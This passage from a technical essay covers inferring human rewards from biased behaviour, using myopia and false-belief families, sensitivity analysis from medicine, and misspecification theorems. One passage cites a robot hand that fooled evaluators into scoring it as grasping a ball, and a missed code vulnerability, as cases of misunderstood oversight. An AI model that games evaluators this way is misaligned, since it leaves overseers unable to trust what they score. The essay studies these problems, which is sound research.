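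For myopia, the family is an interval of discount factors. Write $\pi_{\gamma,T}(R)$ for the Boltzmann-rational policy of someone who plans with discount factor $\gamma$ and transition probabilities $T$, and let $\gamma_0$ be the unbiased discount factor. Then

$$\mathcal S_N^{\text{myopia}}=\big\{\pi_{\gamma_0,T}(R):\ d\big(\pi_{\gamma,T}(R),\hat P_N\big)\le r_N\ \text{ for some }\gamma\in[\gamma_{\min},\gamma_0]\big\}.$$

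For false beliefs, the discount factor stays at $\gamma_0$ and the family is a set $\mathcal T$ of transition models that the person might believe:

$$\mathcal S_N^{\text{belief}}=\big\{\pi_{\gamma_0,T}(R):\ d\big(\pi_{\gamma_0,\tilde T}(R),\hat P_N\big)\le r_N\ \text{ for some }\tilde T\in\mathcal T\big\}.$$

A learner that allows for both biases lets $\gamma$ and $\tilde T$ vary together.

The guarantee fails if the person's bias is outside the family, much as the guarantee of Kim and colleagues fails if a declared bound is too small. They present their bounds as a way to avoid assuming a model of how people act. A bias-shaped set is precise because it is built on an assumed family of such models.

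### Where the families come from

Researchers have already built several families of this kind, mostly for Bayesian learners. Evans and colleagues describe a person by a utility function, a belief about the state of the world, a noise level, a discount parameter $k$, and a type. Discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward at delay $d$ is multiplied by $1/(1+kd)$. The type determines whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they foresee their own changes of mind. A naive planner expects to stick to today's plan, while a sophisticated planner foresees giving in to temptation later and plans around it.

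Evans and colleagues give every component a uniform prior on a bounded interval. A worst-case learner could keep the intervals and drop the priors, which can change the answer. In one of their examples, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. A worst-case learner with the same family would keep both preferences in its set, without using the 0.59 probability.

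In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) provide a family of models for people who act on false beliefs. They assume that a person acts near-optimally given their own beliefs about how the world works, and that these beliefs stay fixed, as they might for someone who has practised steering a robot but still finds the controls unintuitive. Such false beliefs can come from physical intuition, since people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

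The family needs limits, because an unrestricted set of beliefs can explain almost anything. If the record covers only one task, Reddy and colleagues point out, a believed world in which every action leads straight to the best outcome fits the person's actions whatever they do. One of their remedies restricts the believed transitions to

$$\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}T(s'\mid s,a')\,g(a'\mid s,a),$$

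where $g(a'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that someone who takes action $a$ expects the real effect of action $a'$. This family includes a pilot who confuses two thrusters. It leaves out the walker who thinks the closed noodle shop is open, because no real action leads to an open noodle shop. A restriction that makes the set useful for one kind of false belief can therefore exclude another.

Skalse and Abate mention similar models of people who are sensitive to risk. A separate paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), allows any discount function that starts at 1, including hyperbolic discounting and planning that ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate show that the discount function alone does not determine behaviour. In their example, a person buys a gym membership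 (reward −1), exercises (−16) and enjoys the results (30) in three successive steps. If a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+t)$, the full plan is worth $-1-8+10=1$ at the start. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth $-16+15=-1$, so going home looks better.

People with these rewards and this discount function can still behave differently. A resolute planner, who sticks to the preferences held at the start, buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner buys it but then goes home. A sophisticated planner foresees going home and never buys it. A family for hyperbolic discounting therefore has to model how people deal with their own inconsistency as well as how strongly they discount.

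### A known bias can still leave the reward open

Skalse and Abate also prove a result that limits what any such family can achieve. It applies to almost any environment in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, requiring only that the person's actions make some state more or less likely. If the person weighs the next step differently from an unbiased planner, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same biased behaviour but a different optimal policy for the unbiased planner. This holds even if the learner knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data.

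The choice between 1 unit now and $\theta$ units in five steps avoids this problem only because the learner knows that waiting has no other consequences. Suppose instead that choosing to wait might bring an immediate reward $x$ as well. The learner knows that the person's discount factor is 0.90, so the data establish that

$$x+0.90^5\,\theta=1.181 .$$

One solution is $x=0$ and $\theta=2$, which makes waiting worth 1.548 at a discount factor of 0.95. Another is $x=2$ and $\theta=-1.387$, an immediate pleasure followed by a penalty, which makes waiting worth 0.927. Waiting is better than taking the unit now under the first solution but worse under the second, even though the learner has the bias right. A bias-shaped set therefore needs restrictions on the reward function too.

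### One bias with a known direction

With those restrictions in place, the original example is easy to work through. With unlimited data, the learner knows only that $\gamma^5\theta=1.181$. If it allows discount factors from 0.90 to 0.95, the possible values of $\theta$ run from

$$\frac{1.181}{0.95^5}=1.526\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{1.181}{0.90^5}=2.00 .$$

All of them exceed the threshold of 1.292, so they all lead to the same choice. The set contains behavioural frequencies from 59.0% to 74.9%, which is the upper half of the ball that a floor of 0.160 produces. The lower half, which myopia cannot explain, had left the choice undetermined.

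The amount of data still matters. Suppose again that the sample is centred on 59.0%. After 100 observed choices, the statistical radius widens the range of $\theta$ to 1.17–2.52, which is too wide to settle whether waiting is better. From about 231 choices onwards, waiting is better for every value in the set. After 10,000, the range is 1.49–2.05, and more choices can hardly narrow it.

Allowing much stronger myopia does not change this decision. If the discount factor can be as low as 0.5, the lower end of the range stays at 1.526 and the upper end rises to about 37.8. For a single choice at a five-step delay, the learner needs the direction of the bias but not its size.

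The size matters for other choices. With discount factors from 0.90 to 0.95, the set supports waiting for delays of up to 8 steps and taking the immediate unit from 14 steps onwards. It leaves the choice undecided for delays of 9 to 13 steps, where a learner without a model of the bias makes confident mistakes on this person's behalf. If the family extends down to 0.5, the choice is undecided for delays of 9 to 70 steps.

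In the five-step choice, the set supports the same decision as the ordinary estimate, so it adds only a justification. It can change the decision for the person with a discount factor of 0.85, who waits 44.4% of the time. For this person, the ordinary estimate wrongly favours the immediate unit. If the family allows discount factors from 0.85 to 0.95, $\theta$ lies between 1.15 and 2.00, and either option could be better. Waiting could then lose at most 0.11 and taking the unit could lose up to 0.55, so a learner that minimises the largest shortfall waits, which is correct for the myopic person. With a symmetric floor large enough to cover the same counterpart, a learner using the same rule took the immediate unit.

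The correction is harmful if the person is not myopic. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 and a $\theta$ of 1.15 would also wait 44.4% of the time, and for that person the rule loses 0.11 on every choice.

### Biases that pull in opposite directions

Now suppose that the later reward arrives only 70% of the time, and that the person may believe any probability $q$ from 0.7 to 1. This adds possible optimism to possible myopia. The observed frequency is still 59.0%, which now means that

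$$q\,\gamma^5\,\theta=1.181 .$$

The lowest possible $\theta$ belongs to a person who is fully optimistic and not myopic, and the highest to one who is myopic and has correct beliefs:

$$\frac{1.181}{1\times0.95^5}=1.53\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1.181}{0.7\times0.90^5}=2.86 .$$

Because the reward often fails to arrive, waiting is worthwhile only if $\theta$ exceeds $1/(0.7\times0.95^5)=1.85$. This threshold lies inside the range, so whether to wait again depends on $\theta$.

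| What the set allows | Range of $\theta$ | Wait if $\theta$ exceeds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Later reward always arrives* | | | |
| Floor of 0.160, any direction | 1.11 to 2.00 | 1.29 | Open |
| Discount factor 0.90 to 0.95 | 1.53 to 2.00 | 1.29 | Wait |
| Discount factor 0.50 to 0.95 | 1.53 to 37.8 | 1.29 | Wait |
| *Later reward arrives 70% of the time* | | | |
| Discount factor 0.90 to 0.95, correct belief | 2.18 to 2.86 | 1.85 | Wait |
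| Discount factor 0.90 to 0.95, belief 0.7 to 1 | 1.53 to 2.86 | 1.85 | Open |

Myopia makes people wait less often than they should, so if it is the only possible bias, a person who waits more than half the time must have a good reason to wait. But optimism makes people wait more often than they should. If it is possible too, the person may be overrating the reward they are waiting for, and it is again unclear whether waiting is the better choice.

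Opposing biases also remove most of the advantage over a ball. The set now contains unbiased frequencies from 41.4% to 74.9%, slightly wider than the 43.0% to 74.9% given by a floor of 0.160. But the set's boundaries still have a meaning that someone can dispute with evidence. Here, the set leads to a recommendation to wait as long as the person's believed probability cannot exceed about 0.83, so a designer deciding whether to trust that recommendation can concentrate on that number.

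### A precedent in causal inference

Medical statisticians have long worked with a fixed allowance for an error that more data cannot remove. Such an error can arise because patients who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody recorded. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, give the example of beta carotene. A 1990 review of observational studies strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among the men who received beta carotene. People who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off, which probably explains the conflicting results.

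A sensitivity model limits how strong such a hidden difference can be, and researchers then work out what follows from that limit. According to Zhao and colleagues, Jerome Cornfield and others carried out the first formal analysis of this kind in 1959, in response to the suggestion that a genetic trait might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. They calculated that, to explain the link, the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people thought this likely, so the calculation strengthened the case that smoking causes cancer.

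Paul Rosenbaum and Zhiqiang Tan later developed general versions, which *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) compares. Rosenbaum's model takes two people with the same recorded traits and assumes that their odds of receiving the treatment differ by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. Tan's model compares a person's odds given everything relevant with the odds that the recorded traits alone imply. Write $e(x)$ for the probability of treatment given recorded traits $x$, and $e(x,u)$ for the probability given the hidden trait $u$ as well. Tan's model requires

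$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Lambda .$$

With $\Lambda=1$ the hidden trait has no influence, and with an unlimited $\Lambda$ it can have any influence. The researcher chooses $\Lambda$ from knowledge of the subject, and $\Lambda$ does not shrink as the sample grows. Zhao and colleagues account for sampling error separately by repeatedly resampling the data, recalculating the range of possible effects each time, and using the spread of the results to widen the range. Part of the final interval's width therefore shrinks with more data and part remains, as with a statistical radius plus a bias allowance.

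Researchers have also applied the idea to reinforcement learning. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns Tan's inequality into an ambiguity set over the policies that could have produced the data. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) explains that the limit is necessary because, without further assumptions, the bounds on how the environment responds to actions typically rule out almost nothing. Its method calculates the worst case under a fixed limit, then repeats the calculation with larger limits to see how the answer changes.

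Applying Tan's inequality to the myopic person means comparing their odds of waiting, 1.44, with the unbiased counterpart's, 2.99, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 2.08. A set with that $\Lambda$ contains frequencies from 40.8% to 74.9% and values of $\theta$ from 1.05 to 2.00, so it leaves the choice open. This is slightly worse than the floor. Tan's model is a good precedent for an allowance that does not shrink, but it treats both directions of bias alike, and the advantage of a bias-shaped set in this example comes from using the direction of the bias.

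The analogy is also imperfect. In a medical study, the hidden probabilities must average to the observed one, because the observed patients are a mixture of people with different hidden traits. Unbiased behaviour has no such connection to the observed behaviour, because everyone in the record acts with the bias.

Medical applications show why it helps to limit errors jointly across decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes studies of sepsis treatment and of a trial for autistic children in which doctors made several decisions in a row. When a hidden factor could influence every decision separately, the bounds became uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5. When it could influence only one named decision, comparisons between treatment policies held up to a $\Gamma$ above 5. Separate allowances multiply, so allowing a factor of 1.5 at each of five decisions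 gives a combined factor of about 7.6. A family of myopic planners avoids some of this growth because a single discount factor has to explain all of a person's choices.

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) points out that Tan's model imposes the same limit $\Lambda$ on the hidden influence for everyone, although a few people may be extreme. Peer pressure might make some people almost certain to smoke, for example, and raising $\Lambda$ to cover them widens the range for everybody. One earlier proposal limits the average strength of the hidden influence instead. The same problem arises with discount factors. An interval from 0.90 to 0.95 might suit most members of a group but fail for a few, and a learner that pools their choices would have to either stretch the interval for everyone or leave those few uncovered.

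*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) recommends choosing the limit by comparing the hidden factor with a recorded one. If a doctor doubts that anything unrecorded could influence treatment as much as age does, the measured influence of age suggests an upper limit. A similar comparison for human bias would require some bias that has already been measured.

### The price of a richer family

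Adding a planner to the family can enlarge the feasible set but never shrink it, because every reward that fit the demonstrations under an old planner still fits them. A family that included every conceivable bias would be the safest, but it would rule out almost no rewards.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove a similar result for people who score an AI system's behaviour and may misunderstand what it did. They mention a robot hand positioned between a camera and a ball. Evaluators sometimes believed the hand was grasping the ball and scored it accordingly. Given the evaluators' beliefs, the learner could credit the score to grasping, which they meant to reward.

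In their model, a person cares about certain features of behaviour, and a vector $v$ gives the value of each feature. A matrix $A$ lists the features that each possible behaviour really has, so $Av$ gives the true value of each behaviour. A second matrix $B$ lists the features that the person believes are in what they see, so $Bv$ gives the scores the person assigns. A human belief model consists of the features, the two matrices, and a linear space $V$ of permitted vectors $v$. The learner knows the model and the scores, and tries to find $Av$.

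It can do so only up to an ambiguity. If some permitted $v'$ has $Bv'=0$, adding it to $v$ leaves every score unchanged but may change the true values by $Av'$. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes:

$$\mathrm{Amb}=\{Av':\ v'\in V,\ Bv'=0\}.$$

In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator sees no vulnerability in any block, the scores don't show how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours them fits the scores perfectly. Adding a fifth block, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

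The learner is unlikely to know the true model exactly, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute will do. A second model, with matrices $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ and permitted space $\hat V$, covers the first if for every $v$ in $V$ there is a $\hat v$ in $\hat V$ with

$$\hat A\hat v=Av\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat B\hat v=Bv .$$

The substitute can thus reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the true model allows, though it may use different features.

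By their Theorem 3.2, the ambiguity of a covering model contains the ambiguity of the true model. This follows from the definitions. Take any change $Av'$ in the true model's ambiguity, so that $Bv'=0$. Covering means there is a $\hat v'$ with $\hat A\hat v'=Av'$ and $\hat B\hat v'=0$, so the same change is in the covering model's ambiguity. A learner that uses a richer model to be safe is therefore left with at least as much ambiguity as under the true model, and possibly more.

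The second half of the theorem is more encouraging because it shows that if the covering model has no ambiguity, the learner recovers the correct values without knowing the true model. A richer covering model does no harm when the data are varied enough to resolve the additional possibilities.

The two-option example is not linear in this way, because the discount factor multiplies the unknown reward, but it still shows the loss of precision. Allowing discount factors from 0.90 to 0.95 instead of 0.90 alone turns a single value of $\theta$ into a range, and observing more five-step choices will not narrow that range to a single value. Adding hyperbolic discounters with $k$ between 0.058 and 0.139 leaves the range unchanged, because they give a five-step reward the same weights as discount factors from 0.95 down to 0.90. A new planner reduces precision only if it explains the observed behaviour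 with a reward that does not explain it under any planner already in the family.

### When the family leaves out the real bias

The main objection to a bias-shaped set is that it gives a precise answer even if the designer chose the wrong biases. In the earlier example, where the reward arrives 70% of the time, suppose that the person is not myopic but mistakenly believes that it always arrives, and that $\theta$ is 1.526. They wait 59.0% of the time, even though waiting is worth only 0.827 and they would be better off taking the unit.

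A learner that allows for myopia but not for optimism infers a $\theta$ between 2.18 and 2.86. These values all exceed the threshold of 1.85, so the learner recommends waiting, which loses 0.173 per choice. A learner that assumed no bias would infer 2.18, which is also wrong, but allowing for myopia only adds values further from the truth. More data would not reveal the problem, because myopic planners can reproduce the observed frequency perfectly.

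A symmetric floor does not depend on the sign of the bias in this way. A floor of 0.175 around the observed behaviour would cover how this person would behave without the bias and leave the choice open, even if nobody had considered optimism.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated mistakes of this kind to study what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

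The experiment used four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. For each type of mistake, it used six random pairs of choice sets per grid. One set in each pair contained the routes the simulated person could choose from, and the other contained the routes the robot assumed the person could choose from. The person picked the best route in their own set, and the robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from the assumed set. Regret is how much less reward the robot then earned than a robot that knew the real choice set.

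| Assumed choice set | Did the person consider the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Contains all the real options and more | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlaps the real one | Yes | −0.001 |
| Partly overlaps the real one | No | 2.059 |

The last case is harmful because the person's choice can be the worst route in the assumed set. Suppose someone takes a long route through lava because their only alternative crosses slightly more lava. If the robot's assumed set omits that alternative but includes shorter and safer routes, the robot infers that the person wants long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. This cannot happen when the assumed set contains all the real options, because the chosen route is then better than at least one other.

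The averages call for some caution because the median regret was zero for every type of mistake, and a few very bad runs produced the high mean in the last row (standard deviation 6.4 across 24 runs). The choice sets were also random rather than based on how people actually overlook things. In a separate test, regret was 0.666 when the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal and the robot did not know this.

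Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This does not mean that adding more biases to a bias-shaped set always improves it. Assuming that the shopper saw everything, which ignores the bias, led to an average loss of 0.228, while assuming the wrong pattern of oversight led to a loss of 2.059. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength often still helped. These results favour a family that includes the unbiased planner and several types of bias over one detailed guess, although neither group tested an ambiguity set.

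They also identify a case in which the mistake can be detected. If the person chooses something outside the assumed set, the robot has seen an event that its model treats as impossible, and it should fall back on a safe default. Similarly, an empty feasible reward set would show that the family is wrong. In the two-option example the feasible set is never empty, because every frequency between 0 and 100% has a $\theta$ that fits it.

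### A small floor around the shaped set

A natural reply to the objection is to combine the two repairs. The named biases give the set its shape, and a small floor $c$ covers what the designer forgot:

$$\mathcal R_N^{c}=\big\{R:\ d\big(f_b(R),\hat P_N\big)\le r_N+c\ \text{ for some } b\in\mathcal B\big\}.$$

Economists have developed a smoother version of this idea. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), a decision-maker has a set $Q$ of models with a substantive rationale but fears that none of them is correct. Models outside the set therefore count too, at a penalty that depends on how far they are from it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) writes this penalty for a model $p$ as

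$$C(p,Q)=\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q),$$

where $c(p,q)$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$. The penalty is zero inside the set and positive outside, so the outside models form a "protective belt" whose influence fades with distance. A hard floor instead gives full weight to everything within $c$ and none to anything beyond it.

In the original example, where the later reward always arrives, a set with the right shape can include a floor and still favour waiting. With discount factors from 0.90 to 0.95 and a floor of 0.05, $\theta$ lies between 1.39 and 2.18, and waiting is better at every value in that range. This would remain true if the floor rose to almost 0.0895, the same limit as for a symmetric ball. But here the family of discount factors already covers the myopia, so the floor can cover other errors. A floor of 0.05 would also cover a person whose discount factor is slightly below the designer's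 limit, down to about 0.884.

The same floor would not correct the learner that overlooked optimism. That learner's range for $\theta$ would widen from 2.18–2.86 to 1.99–3.11, which still excludes the true value of 1.526, and the learner would still recommend waiting. For the range to include the true value, the floor would have to be 0.175, as large as a learner with no family of biases would need.

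## How far a small error about behaviour shifts the inferred reward

Floors and bias-shaped sets both limit the distance between behaviours, but an assistant acts on a reward. A floor of a few percentage points is therefore useful only if people who behave that similarly also want similar things. If a tiny change in behaviour could change the inferred reward to almost any other, any floor above zero would leave nearly every reward possible.

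Two groups have proved theorems about how errors in a behavioural model affect the inferred reward, and they reached opposite conclusions. Hong and colleagues expect better models of people to produce better rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. The theorems are compatible because they use different assumptions and different measures of error.

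### A tiny bias aimed at the data

Hong and colleagues study a learner that estimates a reward's unknown parameters $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance from the estimate $\hat\theta$ to the true $\theta^\ast$. They measure the error in the learner's model of human behaviour by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction. For their negative result, they take the largest divergence over all states and all values of $\theta$, so if it is small, the model is nearly right everywhere.

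Their Theorem 2 covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. Take any behavioural model, any record of behaviour and any $\varepsilon>0$, however small. Then there is a person who differs from the model by less than $\varepsilon$, but for whom

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\ast\|_2^2\;>\;\tfrac12\,\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|_2^2 .$$

The right-hand side is half the largest squared error possible. (Strictly, this needs an estimate towards the edge of the permitted range. An estimate in the exact middle can only be wrong by half the range, which is a quarter of the largest squared error.)

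The proof puts a very narrow band around each recorded action and makes the person unusually likely to choose actions inside the bands. This barely changes the person's overall behaviour because the bands are so narrow, but they contain all the data. In the simplest example, the person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, which favours low numbers when $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The only recorded choice is $a=1$, so a Boltzmann learner infers that $\theta$ is near 1. The true $\theta$ is near 0, but the person is a billion times more likely to pick a number very close to 1 than the model predicts.

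If the sliver is $10^{-12}$ wide, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), but this person then lands in the sliver about three times in 10,000 choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem as showing that arbitrarily small model errors can cause almost arbitrarily large reward errors. That is true when the record is fixed first and a person is then designed to make it misleading. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely. The construction also has little bearing on a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, because nearly all further choices by the same person would fall outside the sliver and pull the estimate back towards 0.

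### When the error stays in proportion

The positive result excludes such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. As $\theta$ varies, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c>0$. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as $\theta$ rises cannot become attractive again as it rises further. Under this assumption, Theorem 3 gives

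$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^\ast\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,f_{\theta^\ast})\big],$$

where $P$ is the person's behaviour, $f_{\theta^\ast}$ is what the model predicts for someone with the true reward, and the average on the right runs over the states the person visits.

For unlimited data the reason is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood under the learner's model, which is lowest at $\hat\theta$. Because $L$ curves upwards by at least $c$,

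$$\frac{c}{2}\|\theta^\ast-\hat\theta\|_2^2\;\le\;L(\theta^\ast)-L(\hat\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,f_{\theta^\ast})-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,f_{\hat\theta})\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,f_{\theta^\ast}).$$

Multiplying by $2/c$ gives the bound. The estimate can move far from the truth only if the model is badly wrong about the true reward or the likelihood is nearly flat.

Log-concavity can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on Theorem 3 in such cases could infer a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

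The bound holds in the choice between 1 unit now and $\theta$ units in five steps. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 2.5, the learner's model has a $c$ of 0.25. The divergence between the myopic person and the model is 0.061 nats, so the error in $\theta$ is at most 0.70, compared with an actual error of 0.47. The bound is in proportion to the bias, but it only places the true $\theta$ between 0.83 and 2.22. Waiting becomes worthwhile at 1.292, so the bound doesn't settle whether to wait.

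### Eighty nats

Using Theorem 3 requires a figure for the divergence, and Hong and colleagues derive limits for two biases. For myopia, Corollary 5 compares a person who plans with discount factor $\gamma_P$ with a learner that assumes $\gamma_L$:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,f_{\theta^\ast})\big]\;\le\;\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_L)(1-\gamma_P)}\;|\gamma_L-\gamma_P| ,$$

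where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest size of a reward at any step. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this comes to

$$\frac{2\times4\times1}{0.05\times0.10}\times0.05=80\ \text{nats}.$$

Bounded rewards imply a lower ceiling on the divergence without any theorem about myopia. At a discount factor of 0.95, an endless stream of rewards between −1 and 1 is worth between −20 and 20, so the values of two actions differ by at most 40. The model therefore gives the lowest-valued of four actions a probability of at least $1/(1+3e^{40})$. The divergence cannot exceed the negative logarithm of that number, about 41 nats. A limit of 80 is therefore vacuous, because every reward function within these bounds already satisfies it.

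Corollary 5 drops below the ceiling only once the person's discount factor is above about 0.933. To guarantee a divergence of 1 nat, the two discount factors have to agree to within 0.0003. The corollary for false beliefs is no tighter:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,f_{\theta^\ast})\big]\;\le\;\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P ,$$

where $\Delta_P$ adds up the differences between the believed and true probabilities of each next state, for the action where that total is largest. A person who misplaces one percentage point of probability has a $\Delta_P$ of 0.02, and the limit is 64 nats. Real divergences can be thousands of times smaller, as the 0.061 nats in the two-option example shows. The corollaries establish that the error vanishes as the bias does, but a designer could not use them to size an ambiguity set.

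### Grids, landers and ten people

Experiments are a better guide to the size of the reward error. Hong and colleagues first simulated people on three 8-by-4 grids with lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1, where a move goes in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal even when the danger made the waypoint a better choice. Others were myopic and settled for the waypoint. The learner worked from exact long-run behaviour, so there was no sampling error. On all three maps, the reward error grew no faster than in proportion to the divergence.

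The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner inferred the pad's horizontal position from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning to fly.

Ten real people then played a version with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the flights, trained one policy to imitate them, and treated that policy as the true human behaviour. They started with a learner that assumed near-optimal flying, then gradually mixed the human policy into its model. The reward error fell as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error.

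This is the best evidence that natural biases do less damage than adversarial ones, but the tests were easy. Each reward had only one unknown number, in a short range. In the grids the learner searched between 1 and 4, so it could never be wrong by more than 2. Pooling data from ten people also averages out their individual peculiarities. Mixing in the human policy moves the model straight towards the right answer, whereas a researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model may move it in a different direction.

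### What a Boltzmann learner can safely get wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines robustness to a wrong behavioural model by how close the inferred reward is to the true one. Suppose a person with reward $R$ behaves as $g(R)$, while the learner assumes the behavioural model $f$. With unlimited data, the learner infers some $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R)=g(R)$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $\hat R$ is close enough to $R$, whatever $R$ is. The full definition also requires that the inferred reward is close enough when $f$ is correct, and that the learner never sees behaviour that $f$ rules out for every reward. In this paper, "close enough" means that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

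Boltzmann rationality tolerates many errors about behaviour under the looser standard. A Boltzmann learner infers that the most common action in each state is the best one. This is correct for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever the exact pattern of their mistakes. Under the stricter standard, the model tolerates only a wrong inverse temperature, which rescales the whole reward without changing the ranking.

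A learner that assumes perfect optimality takes the set of actions a person chooses in each state to be exactly the set of optimal actions. If the person takes even one suboptimal action, or never takes one of the optimal ones, the learner infers a reward with different optimal policies.

Myopia can break the condition that protects the Boltzmann learner, as it does for the person with a discount factor of 0.85, who chooses the worse option more often. Both models therefore fail by either standard when the discount factor or the transition function is wrong. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would.

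### Identical behaviour, opposite interests

The later paper measures how close two rewards are with a STARC distance. The calculation removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescales what remains to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. Rewards that rank policies identically are at distance 0, rewards that rank them in opposite order are at distance 1, and unrelated rewards are near 0.5. When a learner optimises the wrong reward, a small distance between that reward and the right one limits the possible loss, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

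By Theorem 4 of that paper, a learner with the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5, however slight the mistake. This applies to the optimal and Boltzmann models and, in any environment where actions matter, to any model that is insensitive to potential shaping. Potential shaping moves reward between time steps:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. Along any path the added terms cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. So $R$ and $R'$ rank policies identically for anyone who discounts by $\gamma$.

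Changes to the reward that cancel under one discount factor do not cancel under a different one. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states. A walker at $s_0$ can go straight to $s_2$ or take a detour through $s_1$. Add $0.90x$ to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract $x$ from the second. For a walker with a discount factor of 0.90, the loss on the second leg is discounted to $0.90x$ and exactly cancels the gain. At 0.95 the loss is discounted to $0.95x$, so the changes make the detour worse by $0.05x$.

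Let all other rewards be zero, and take two myopic people with an inverse temperature of 2, one with $x=20$ and one with $x=-20$. Both take the detour half the time. Without the bias, the first would take it 12% of the time and the second 88%. A learner that sees only their behaviour infers the same reward for both. Their interests are opposite, at distance 1, so by the triangle inequality the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from at least one of them. A smaller bias doesn't reduce this error if $x$ can be any size, because a discount factor of 0.949 has the same effect when $x$ is 1,000.

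The floor would have to be 0.38 to cover both counterparts. As $x$ grows, the floor approaches 0.5, where the ambiguity set contains every possible frequency. If the learner considers every reward function, the pessimistic view is correct, and a floor that is always safe rules out almost no rewards.

False beliefs have the same effect because they allow reward to shift between the possible outcomes of one action without changing behaviour. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where a person believes that going right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these outcomes, while another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching values for the other directions, the two reward functions produce the same behaviour in someone who holds this belief. If moves are actually deterministic,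 going right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

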